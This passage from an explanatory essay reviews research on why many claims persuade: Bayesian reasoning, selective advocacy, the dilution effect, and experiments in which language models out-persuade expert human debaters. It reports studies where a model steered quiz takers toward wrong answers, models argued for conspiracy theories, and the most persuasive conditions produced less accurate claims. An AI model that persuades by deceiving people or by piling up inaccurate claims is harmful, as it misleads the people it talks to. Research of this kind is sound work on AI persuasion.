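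People in the conspiracy experiments changed their beliefs much less than a list of independent claims would justify. In the first experiment's baseline, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, which is equivalent to dividing the odds by about 1.8. If the 26 claims had contributed equally and independently, each would have divided the odds by only about 1.02. This treats the average participant as one person, so it is only a rough guide. Ten independent claims that each divided the odds by 1.2 would have taken the same person from 80.5% to about 40%. Either most of the claims were very weak evidence, or they overlapped, or participants gave them less weight than they deserved. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

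### Ten claims from one source

The ratios can be multiplied only if the claims are independent, meaning that for a listener who already knew whether the policy works, hearing one claim would not change how likely the others were. Reports from ten separate towns might meet this condition. If all ten reports trace back to attendance figures from the same town, they count only once, and the listener should stop at 55%. Hearing the same finding from a newspaper, a minister and a charity makes it seem better supported, even though all three are relying on one set of figures.

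Distinct claims can have the same problem if one person vouches for all of them. Suppose the ten reports cover ten different towns but come from a single author, and the listener thinks there is a 1% chance that this author would have invented a rise in every town whatever happened. An honest author who looked at ten towns would find a rise in all ten only about six times in a thousand if the policy worked, and about once in a thousand if it did not. Invention, at ten in a thousand, is therefore a serious rival explanation. The combined ratio falls from 6.2 to about 1.5, and the listener should end up about 59% confident that the policy worked.

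This is partly true of a conversation with a chatbot, since every claim comes from the same model. If the model gets one statistic wrong, it may get others wrong too. A user who looked up two or three of the claims would learn something about how reliable the rest are, which is a better use of time than asking for more claims.

### Claims chosen by an advocate

Even true claims from separate sources can provide no evidence if someone chose them because they support a conclusion. Suppose 100 towns have tried free bus travel. Attendance will have risen in about 60 of them if the policy works and in about 50 if it does nothing. A campaigner who wants ten success stories can find them in either case. The probability of hearing ten is practically 100% whether or not the policy works, so the likelihood ratio for the whole list is practically 1, and a listener who thought the policy had a 50% chance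 of working should still think so.

The economist Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of situation in 1981 in what economists now call a persuasion game. A seller has information about a product and wants the buyer to think well of it. The seller can withhold information but cannot lie, because the buyer can verify whatever the seller reveals. A sensible buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so a seller with the best possible information will reveal it. The buyer can then infer that a silent seller has something worse, so the seller with the next best information also gains by revealing it, and the same reasoning applies to each seller after that. All sellers therefore disclose their information, except perhaps the one with the worst, who has nothing to gain.

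Applied to the buses, this reasoning makes the number of claims informative. If listeners know that the campaigner has results from all 100 towns, they can infer from a list of ten successes that attendance did not rise in the other 90, which is strong evidence against the policy. The campaigner therefore has to list every success. Each town without a rise has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. A list of 60 successes gives a combined ratio of 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, and listeners should move from 50% to about 88%. A list of 50 gives about 0.13, and they should drop to about 11%. The ten extra claims make this difference only because listeners know the total.

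Audiences seldom know how many facts a speaker chose from. People at one of Gish's debates could not tell how many facts about fossils he had passed over to find the ones he used, and nothing prevented him from including false claims. The number of facts a language model can choose from is unknown but obviously vast. Someone talking to a model should expect it to be able to find ten favourable claims for almost any position, and should give less weight to the length of its list than to the length of a neighbour's. This is awkward for the evidence view, because the broad knowledge that lets a model find the right fact for each person also lets it fill a list for either side.

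There is some evidence on whether people allow for selection. Participants in the Overt version knew that the model would try to change their minds, so they had reason to suspect it of selecting its evidence. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, against 10.9 in the baseline. The interval for the adjusted difference ran from a fall 6.1 points smaller than the baseline's to one 2.5 points larger, so people may have discounted the model's claims by as much as half, or not at all.

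They may have been right not to, because in these conversations the participant chose the objections. If someone doubts the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave, the model has to address the flag and cannot switch to an easier question. If the landing had been faked, there might have been no answer as good as the rod that held the flag out. An advocate who has to respond to particular points has less room to select evidence than one who gives a prepared speech.

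If many claims persuade by giving people evidence, the model should persuade less when a theory is at least partly true. Costello and colleagues had a web-searching model judge how true each participant's theory was. In the first experiment's baseline, belief fell by 13.4 points among people whose theories it judged false or mostly false, compared with 11.0 points among everyone. Across both experiments, belief fell by about 20 points on average for theories that the moon landing was a hoax and by close to zero for theories about MKUltra, a real CIA programme of mind-control experiments. Only 17 people chose MKUltra, and the topic comparisons have no control group, so this evidence is suggestive at most. Researchers have also had models argue in favour of conspiracy theories, which tests more directly whether an advocate can be as persuasive when arguing for the wrong side.

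## The view that weak extra claims harm an argument

Some psychologists argue that adding weak reasons to strong ones makes a case less persuasive, because listeners judge a case by the average quality of its reasons and not by their total. On this view, a speaker with three good reasons and seven mediocre ones should give only the three good ones. If claims persuade as evidence, however, the other seven should help a little, because even weak evidence counts for something.

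### Adding and averaging

If listeners add up what they hear, every favourable point moves them further towards the speaker, and no favourable point can do damage. The psychologist Norman Anderson, who studied how people form impressions, proposed that they average instead. On his rule, the judgement is the weighted mean of the starting opinion and each point:

judgement = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …)

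Here s₀ is the starting opinion, s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of the points, and each w is the weight the listener gives that item.

Suppose all the weights are equal and a listener starts at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Two points of strength 8 bring the judgement to (2 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 6. Two more points of strength 8 would raise it to 34 / 5 = 6.8, but two points of strength 4 would lower it to 26 / 5 = 5.2, even though a single point of strength 4, heard alone, would have raised the judgement from 2 to 3.

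Under this rule, an extra point lowers the listener's judgement only if it is weaker than that judgement, so a speaker need not use only the very best point. A point of strength 7 would raise the judgement from 6 to 6.25, even though it is weaker than the two points before it. Further strong points also keep helping, though by less each time, because they reduce the starting opinion's share of the average.

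Under Bayes' rule, a listener who averages the strength of a speaker's claims is making a mistake, unless a weak claim is also a sign that the speaker has run out of better ones.

### Irrelevant facts and weak arguments

The name "dilution effect" comes from a 1981 paper by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, who found that irrelevant details made people's predictions about others less extreme. In an invented example, people might expect very good marks from a student who reads for fifty hours a week, but merely good marks if they also learn that she has two brothers. Having brothers is irrelevant to her marks, so the prediction should not change.

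Other researchers have since offered explanations that don't involve averaging. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, concluded from two experiments that irrelevant details change how well a person seems to fit a category. Details that make someone a less typical example weaken the prediction, while typical details can remove or reverse the dilution effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to the assumption, normal in conversation, that whatever someone mentions is relevant. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, used simple perceptual stimuli and asked people to judge likelihood ratios directly. They too attribute the effect to the inferences people draw.

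Weak arguments, unlike irrelevant facts, bear on the question but support the conclusion poorly. In *Argument Integration and Attitude-Change*, Friedrich and colleagues (1996) tested their effect with a message in favour of compulsory final examinations for university students. They varied the number of strong arguments, the number of weak ones and how much the issue affected the reader, in every combination. Earlier studies had disagreed, but here the weak arguments clearly reduced the effect of the strong ones. The thoughts that readers listed suggested that they were combining favourable and unfavourable reactions into one opinion.

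The weak arguments in this line of research were often very weak. *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) quotes one from Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 materials, which compared giving exams to graduate students but not undergraduates to racial discrimination. A reader may conclude that someone who argues like this is unreliable and doubt their good arguments as well. That would harm the speaker even if readers don't average the strength of the arguments, and it might not happen with sensible but minor points.

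### Adding a minor benefit

In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) used additions of this milder kind. Across seven studies, they compared people who put an offer together with people who judged it. The presenters chose between a shorter and a longer version, and each evaluator saw only one of the two.

| Offer | Judgement of the shorter version | Judgement of the longer version | Presenters who chose the longer version |
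|---|---|---|---|
| Music player and cover, with or without one free song | $242 | $177 | 11 of 12 |
| Hotel with a five-star pool, with or without a three-star restaurant | $109 a night | $92 a night | 54 of 75 |
| $750 fine for littering, with or without two hours of community service | Severity 5.8 out of 7 | Severity 5.2 out of 7 | 25 of 29 |
| $1,750 scholarship, with or without $15 for textbooks | Generosity 4.3 out of 7 | Generosity 3.3 out of 7 | 32 of 50 |

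Most presenters added the minor item, and evaluators then thought less of the whole. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz explain the gap by suggesting that presenters judge each item separately, while evaluators form one overall impression. In a later study they told some people to memorise the parts of the scholarship and others to form a general impression of it. Evaluators who were memorising judged more as if they were adding up the value of the parts, and presenters who were forming an impression became better at predicting the evaluators' judgements.

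These examples involve products and penalties, and arguments could work differently. A hotel's restaurant may affect what people think of the hotel, but whether smoking makes a car smell is irrelevant to whether smoking causes cancer. Weaver, Hock and Garcia therefore compared real public campaigns that listed ten reasons with versions that kept only the strongest two or three.

Among 34 smokers, those who read ten reasons to quit rated their inclination to quit at 3.9 out of 7, and those who read the best two rated it at 5.4. Among 107 students, the intention to vote was 5.5 after ten reasons and 6.3 after three. A study of exercise found the same pattern only in people who enjoy thinking hard, as the averaging account predicts. Less reflective people leaned slightly, though not reliably, towards the longer list. When the researchers asked another 34 people to choose the better anti-smoking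 campaign, 88% picked the ten reasons.

### The fourth claim

An extra claim could also do harm even if it isn't weak. The marketing researchers Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson proposed in 2014 that a long list reminds people that someone is trying to sell them something. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Make three claims when trying to persuade* (2014), each claim up to the third improves people's impression. At the fourth, people who know that the source wants to persuade them become sceptical of all the claims.

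Priceonomics, a website about business and data, describes one of the tests. Students read up to six claims about a cereal, such as that it was healthier, tastier or crunchier, and rated how convinced they were from 1 to 7. The claims came either from the packaging or from an objective source such as a consumer magazine. Ratings peaked at three claims only when the source had something to sell. MarketingExperiments, a research blog for marketers, adds that people who are handling many messages quickly are less likely to become suspicious after the third claim. If so, this suspicion would protect a relaxed shopper better than the audience of a fast debate, who would need it much more.

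Treating three as a general limit would be a mistake. "Crunchier" is unsupported praise from an interested party, so a sixth word like it adds almost nothing except another sign of salesmanship. A sixth fact that a listener could look up may add more. Researchers writing for the Rotman School of Management predicted that nine arguments would make a source seem both more expert and more biased than three would, and that the two impressions would cancel out.

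### Minor side effects in drug advertisements

The largest set of experiments on dilution concerns American drug commercials, which list trivial side effects along with dangerous ones to meet the regulator's rules. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, ran six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In one, 804 people heard a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78-second version, and half heard a version three seconds shorter that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe, at 5.43 out of 7, compared with 5.62 for those who heard the shorter one.

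Inattention does not explain this, because those who heard the full version remembered more of the serious side effects. People who remembered more of these side effects thought the drug more dangerous only if they had heard the shorter version.

Another experiment used an invented sleeping pill with four serious side effects, including suicidal thoughts and severe liver problems. Participants gave it an average severity rating of 5.85. When the list also included headache and dry mouth, the rating fell to 5.52. A third group saw all six side effects, with the serious ones in large red type, and gave a rating of 5.84. Sivanathan and Kakkar take this as support for averaging, since emphasis should lead people to give the serious effects more weight.

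The small drop in the rating suggests that readers were already giving the minor effects little weight. Assuming headache and dry mouth would have rated 2 on their own, equal weighting of all six effects would have lowered the rating from 5.85 to about 4.6. Under the same assumption, the actual rating of 5.52 implies that readers gave each minor effect only about a fifth of the weight of a serious one.

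Across the experiments, ratings of the longer and shorter lists differed by about 0.29 standard deviations, a small but consistent effect. Sivanathan and Kakkar write that the diluted ratings made the drugs more attractive, but this is less certain because they found no direct effect of the longer lists on attractiveness. They inferred the link from a statistical model in which the longer list lowers perceived severity, and lower severity goes with greater attraction.

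### How solid the evidence is

Researchers have found dilution in many settings, but several of the striking results come from small groups. Only 42 people priced the music player, and it is hard to believe that one free song lowers its value by $65. ConversionXL, a company that studies online marketing, has criticised the published work for its small samples.

The smoking study has a similar problem. Participants also rated the reasons one at a time, giving the two strongest an average of 6.6 out of 7 and the other eight an average of 5.8. The mean of all ten is about 6.0, so averaging predicts a modest drop when people see the whole list. Smokers who saw all ten rated the consequences of smoking at 4.8, against 6.4 for those who saw two reasons. Either something besides averaging contributed to the drop, or the small sample exaggerated it.

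Some findings go the other way. Chaiken's involved readers changed their minds more after six arguments than after two, which averaging allows if the extra four were as good as the rest. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012) found in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* that a little negative information could make people like a product more if they were reading without much effort. This is harder to explain by averaging, because a negative point should always lower the average of a good impression. The order of the information also mattered, which a simple average ignores.

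### Why chatbots persuade with dozens of claims

The models in the conspiracy experiments made dozens of claims per conversation and still reduced belief. This is consistent with averaging, which allows a long list to persuade. In the example above, two strong points and two weak ones moved the listener from 2 to 5.2. Averaging predicts only that the strong points alone would have done better, and Costello and colleagues did not compare the model's full set of claims with its best few.

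Their Concise condition comes closest to testing this. It cut the claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation, but the share that were specific and empirical changed little, from 47.6% in the baseline to 44.5%. If every claim had a strength of 6 and the listener started at 2, averaging would bring the listener to about 5.8 after 18 claims and about 5.9 after 26. Averaging therefore fits the finding that the shorter replies did no worse, but that finding does not show whether three excellent claims would have done better than both.

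Participants may also have found all the model's claims strong, leaving no weak ones to dilute the argument. Costello and colleagues' classification of the claims counts against this. In the first experiment, 24% were "minimal" claims that did not bear on whether the theory was true, for example that Kennedy and Oswald went to the same hospital. These resemble the irrelevant details in the 1981 study. Participants may still have found them impressive, but this explanation remains untested because the researchers did not ask them to rate individual claims or randomly vary how strong the claims were.

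Many of the dilution experiments used short, fixed messages, and a conversation might work differently because the model can reply to objections. The Single Message condition tested part of this. One fixed message had most of the conversation's effect, so a long list can persuade without any exchange. However, that message responded to the participant's own reasons, unlike the text on a cereal packet.

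Listeners may also pick out the few points that matter to them and ignore the rest. In Anderson's terms, they would give most claims a weight close to zero, so those claims would cause little dilution. The experiment with red type shows that dilution can disappear when people's attention is directed to the strongest items, but the researchers chose those items. In the conspiracy conversations, participants whose belief had fallen mostly credited facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own case. This fits the explanation, but they wrote only a sentence or two and did not say which claims they had ignored. If they ignored most of them, a model loses little by adding claims, and each one is another chance to address the point on which a particular person's belief depends.

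## Does making more claims cause more persuasion? Experiments with language models

We learn little from the conspiracy experiments about whether forty claims persuade better than ten. Three sets of British experiments come closer to answering that question. The first is the 2025 study with the eight prompts. In the second, models competed with expert human persuaders, and the researchers then slowed some models to human speed. In the third, people could sign a real petition after the conversation, so the researchers could compare what people thought with what they did. Largely the same team ran all three, which makes the methods easy to compare, but the results don't independently confirm one another.

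### The prompt that asked for facts

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the information prompt raised agreement by 10.60 points relative to the control group. The basic prompt, which gave no strategy, raised it by 8.34, so the information prompt was 27% more persuasive. The second-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Two techniques previously studied in human persuaders did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views at length before arguing.

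The information prompt also produced the most claims. To see whether persuasion rose with the number of claims, the researchers averaged the number of claims and the final opinion for each prompt in each of their four rounds of conversations, which gave 32 pairs of averages. Across these pairs, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, which allows for almost no relationship or a nearly perfect one. The slope of 0.30 describes how steeply opinion rises with claims, and the correlation describes how closely the prompts follow that line. Each round had only eight prompts, which is few for estimating a correlation. The information prompt was probably also far from the others, which would make the line depend heavily on that one prompt. With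 it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and with the others it made fewer than 10.

A supplementary analysis covered everything the researchers had randomised, including the model, its post-training and whether it had information about the user. They predicted the average number of claims for each combination of these conditions, then compared how well that number predicted people's final opinions with the best prediction they could make from the combinations directly. Predicted claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers. These figures describe differences between conditions, not why one person changed their mind more than another.

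### Random prompts and uncontrolled claims

A computer chose each participant's prompt at random, so differences in opinion between the prompts are effects of the prompts. The number of claims depended on the prompt, the model and how the conversation went, so it was not randomly assigned. We can read 0.30 points as the effect of one more claim only if we assume that prompts changed opinions only by changing the number of claims, which statisticians call an exclusion restriction.

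Suppose a school gives a new maths textbook to randomly chosen classes, and their marks rise. The new book has more exercises and also clearer explanations. The experiment shows that the book works, but not how much the exercises contributed, even though the classes with more exercises got higher marks. Similarly, a prompt that asks a language model for facts may also make its messages longer, add references to official reports and leave less room for questions, any of which could change opinions.

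The effects of post-training also suggest that persuasion depended on more than the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how far each possible reply would move the user, and had it pick the best of at least 12 candidates. Among the open models that the researchers had prepared for conversation themselves, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. Among the commercial models in the last experiment, the same method added 0.80 points and 0.32 claims, a similar share. The selected replies must have been more persuasive for other reasons, perhaps because their claims were more relevant.

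A comparison between conversations and fixed messages is harder to interpret. With GPT-4o, conversations were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message that participants only read, and with GPT-4.5 they were 52% more persuasive. The message therefore had about 71% and 66% of the conversation's effect with presumably a small part of the material, which fits diminishing returns. However, the message also couldn't answer objections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of material.

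The number of claims may also depend on the model. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tests what happens when people learn that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, reports 12,681 claims in 6,324 messages that a newer model wrote on 60 of the issues from the 2025 experiments. That is 2.01 claims per message, against 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. The paper gives the newer model as the most obvious reason for the difference, but notes that nobody had compared the models under controlled conditions. The prompts may also explain part of the difference, because the 0.70 figure is an average over prompts that mostly did not ask for facts.

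### Models against expert persuaders

If models persuade by making many claims quickly, they should beat even very good human persuaders, who cannot type that fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), using text conversations about ten British policy proposals. A computer matched each participant with either a model or a human persuader, and participants were not told which. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all had the information prompt from the 2025 experiments. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

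The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. Most could win prizes of up to £1,000, and some also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did compared with the models. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals by vote and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | Models' lead (points) |
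|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none did better than the models' average. The best, a debater, was 4.0 points below it. Persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who had relied on facts.

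Part of the models' lead may come from the chat program. It disabled copying and pasting, to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and blocked persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaigner who can paste prepared answers would deliver facts faster. The participants were also strangers to their persuaders, and a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive by text message than a debater.

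### Holding a model to human speed

The debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and spent about 95 seconds on each. The models wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a limited version of the models that waited about 92 seconds before replying and aimed for an average of 51 words.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers adjusted the instruction each day so that the average over the whole experiment would come out right:

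next day's target = (debaters' average − share collected × models' average so far) / (1 − share collected)

For example, suppose a quarter of the conversations are complete and the models have averaged 70 words. The next target is (51 − 0.25 × 70) / 0.75, or about 45 words. The actual final average was 55 words.

The researchers compared the limited models with 43 of the debaters, who had returned after two four-hour coaching sessions. The coaching tool let them practise against the model that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the model would have written at any point in those conversations.

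| | Models without limits | Models with limits | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds before each reply | Under 1 | 92 | 110 |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 | About 4.5 |
| Points behind the models without limits | – | 4.2 | 4.1 |

(The debaters' claim count is calculated from the size of their increase after coaching.)

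The limits removed the models' lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The cut in claims may have caused this, but the table shows that the limits also changed length and pace. Both kinds of model conversation had about the same number of turns, so the models without limits wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation and the limited ones about 350. People talking to a limited model also spent nearly ten minutes waiting for it.

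Waiting may bore people or make them feel ignored, which would make them harder to persuade. It may also give them time to think of objections, which the researchers consider a possible disadvantage of slower messages. Participants rated the limited models about 12 points out of 100 lower on both the strength of their arguments and how much they had taught, and about 6 or 7 points lower on enjoyment and feeling understood. The larger drop in the ratings for arguments and teaching fits the explanation that the main loss was information, though people also lost some enjoyment.

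The conspiracy experiments left open whether persuasion depends on claims per word. That now looks less likely, because the limited models here made about 3.4 claims per hundred words, against 1.9 for the models without limits, but were much less persuasive. A higher concentration of facts therefore does not explain why the longer conversations were more persuasive.

### The coached debaters' extra claims

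Coaching made the debaters argue more like the model, with 19% more words per message and 54% more claims per conversation. Their effect on agreement rose by only 1.0 point, and the interval, from −0.5 to 2.5, includes zero. This is some evidence against the idea that the models persuade more because they make more claims.

The coaching experiment is weaker evidence against an effect of claim count than the 54% rise in claims suggests. That rise was only about 1.6 claims, from about 3 to about 4.5, which would add about half a point at the 2025 rate of 0.30 points per claim. The limited models give a more generous estimate. Their claims fell from 37 to 12, equivalent to halving about 1.6 times, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. If the drop in claims caused all of that loss, each halving removed about 2.6 points, and the debaters' increase should have added about 1.6 points.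 Both predictions lie within the interval, so the coaching experiment was too small to contradict either.

The tie is harder to explain, because the limited models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters. At 2.6 points per doubling, the models should have been more than three points ahead, but the interval rules out a lead that large. Either the debaters chose their claims better, or people were less patient with the models' slow, short messages, or the number of claims matters less than the comparison of fast and slow models suggests.

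Across 13 groups of conversations in the first two experiments, the average number of claims nevertheless accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups. The researchers counted claims on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling counts the same. The fit was about as good among the human groups alone, but there were only four of those. When the researchers analyzed the numbers of claims and words together, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. After they adjusted for the number of claims, the difference in persuasion between people and models shrank to about a point in one direction or the other and was no longer reliable. These are still associations, and a group that makes more claims may be more persuasive because it knows more about the subject.

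On a logarithmic scale, each additional claim adds less persuasion than the one before, which could reconcile these results with the conspiracy experiment in which Costello and colleagues found no loss from shorter replies. The shorter replies had only a third fewer claims. At 2.6 points per halving, the expected loss would be about 1.5 points, which is at the edge of their interval.

### Why a larger number might persuade

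Hackenburg and colleagues name three possible reasons why conversations with more claims persuade better, and their data cannot separate them.

The simplest explanation is that every claim adds a little, as the evidence view predicts. Another is that a long list is more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has a 10% chance of being that argument. The chance that a list includes it is then 27% with three claims, 72% with twelve and 92% with twenty-four. Returns diminish because later claims mostly reach people whom an earlier claim has already convinced. The last explanation is that people take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, as Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students seemed to do.

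In the 2025 experiments, some models had information about the user in advance, such as their starting opinion and their reasons for it. This increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, which suggests that finding the right argument is not the main difficulty. The evidence is weak, though, because users normally reveal such reasons during the conversation anyway.

Psychologists generally expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster, so persuasion by sheer number of claims should fade quickly. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (14% of the original effect), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 (5%), which was no longer distinguishable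 from zero.

The researchers point out that the models' effect did not fade faster than that of human persuaders, though it should have if people had accepted the models' claims with less thought. This evidence is weak, because the interval for the remaining effect ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points for the models and from −1.1 to 1.9 for human persuaders, so either group could have kept almost none of its effect or about a quarter. The follow-up does show that most of the change had disappeared within a year, whether the claims were made quickly or slowly. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the two sets of experiments are comparable, the effect continues to decline well after that.

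### Confident wording

Another possible explanation for the models' success is that they sound more certain, regardless of how many facts they give. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) suggested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, based on a quiz experiment. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. While they decided, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

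Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer that a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's advantage was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the human persuaders wrote about 14.

The researchers then used mediation analysis to look for features of the text that might explain the gap. This method estimates how much more the model uses a feature than people do, and how much more quiz takers comply when a persuader uses it. Multiplying the two gives the part of the gap that the feature might explain. The researchers tested word count, emotional tone, hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "completely" and "totally". When they tested all five together, only maximizers had a reliable effect.

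This suggests that confidence played a small role. Maximizers accounted for about 1.4 of Claude's 7.6 points, less than a fifth. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so the analysis doesn't show whether length had an effect. The researchers did not count claims. They did not plan this analysis in advance, and they caution that maximizers may be a proxy for other features of the model's writing. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

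Hackenburg and colleagues did not find the same pattern in the policy conversations. Their models used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders did. Adjusting for all three left the models' lead as large as before, so confident wording cannot explain it. Such wording may still matter in a quiz, where someone who doesn't know the answer has little to go on except how sure the other person sounds.

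In the quiz, Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each later one, a decline that a single conversation would not show. It came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had detected one such attempt, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They did not become less likely to follow human persuaders in the same situation. People who hear from the same source repeatedly may learn to discount it, even if its long, confident messages persuade them at first.

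### Opinions and signatures

All these results concern the opinions people state or the quiz answers they choose, but campaigners usually want people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter a name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive emails from the organisation, and they could stop halfway.

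The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The information prompt, which had been the best at changing opinions, had no advantage in getting people to sign. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts, but it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the others.

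The second experiment compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 participants. The information strategy was at or near the top for changing opinions but last for gaining signatures, at 16.2 points above the control group. Helping people plan when and how to act gained 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments gained 20.6. Letting the model mix all the techniques gained the most, 23.7 points. Strategies from which people said they had learned more tended to change opinions more (a correlation of 0.85), but they did not tend to gain more signatures (−0.16).

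The information strategy still worked better than no persuasion, and the strategies differed much less in signatures than in opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but they had few data points. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.18 from eight points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies' rankings are better evidence than these correlations that strategies with larger effects on opinions do not necessarily have larger effects on signing.

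The most likely reason is that the conversations changed opinions most among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing most among those who already did. Someone who agrees that pigs should have more space may not need ten more facts about pig farming, but may sign if asked. The researchers did not report how many claims each strategy produced, so they tested the effect of a prompt known to increase claims, not the effect of the number of claims itself.

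Facts may also work better when they are about the action people are asked to take. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, a model prompted to explain what individual donations achieve tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group. The researchers tried no other prompt, so the result does not show that the facts were responsible. About four and a half months later, when participants had a new bonus to give away, neither effect was detectable.

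### Randomising the number of claims

Psychologists in the 1980s assigned the number of arguments at random, but their groups were small, and messages with more arguments were presumably also longer. To isolate the effect of number, an experiment would have to hold the message's length, its pace and the quality of its claims constant, and vary only the number of claims.

Claim quality is the easiest to overlook. A speaker who has to give 24 reasons will normally use the best ones first, so a longer list is also weaker on average. To avoid this, researchers could write 24 accurate claims about, say, free bus travel for teenagers, check in advance how convincing each one is alone, and have a computer draw 3, 6, 12 or 24 of them at random for each participant. The random draw would make the claims in a short list as strong on average as those in a long one.

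Length should be randomized separately from the number of claims. Among participants who get 12 claims, half could be randomly assigned a 300-word version and half a 600-word version that explains the same claims more fully. Researchers could then test whether persuasion rises with length when the claims are fixed, and whether it rises with the number of claims when length is fixed. The two effects are harder to separate at the extremes, since 24 claims in 300 words leaves no room for explanation and 3 claims in 600 words would be tedious. The text should also appear at the same speed for everyone.

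Further variations could distinguish the three explanations. If people treat number as a sign of strength, telling them that the six reasons on the screen come from a list of 24 should make the same six reasons more persuasive. If persuasion depends on finding the right argument, people should change their views a lot when the random draw includes a claim that answers an objection they wrote down beforehand, and hardly at all otherwise. If every claim adds a little, which claims the computer draws should matter less.

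Fixed lists leave out the exchange of a real conversation, so a version with a live model would also be useful. Asking the model for six claims would not be enough, because models followed the word limit only loosely. A second program could count the claims in each draft and return it to the model for revision until the number was right. The researchers would then compare people by the number of claims the computer assigned them, even where a model missed its target.

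Such an experiment is feasible. The comparison between limited models and coached debaters estimated a difference to within about 1.6 points with groups of 1,396 and 1,081 conversations. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points, four groups of 1,200 should be enough to detect it. If the true figure is nearer to one point, the groups would have to be several times larger. Ideally, the experiment would also offer people a petition to sign and contact them again after some months, because an effect of the number of claims on opinions might not last or extend to signatures.

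## Do denser arguments have to be less accurate?

In the British experiments, the conversations with the most claims changed the most opinions, but the totals included false claims as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues report that claims in the 2025 experiments had an average accuracy score of 77 out of 100, and that 81% counted as accurate. But the conditions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This was true of the information prompt, the most persuasive of the eight.

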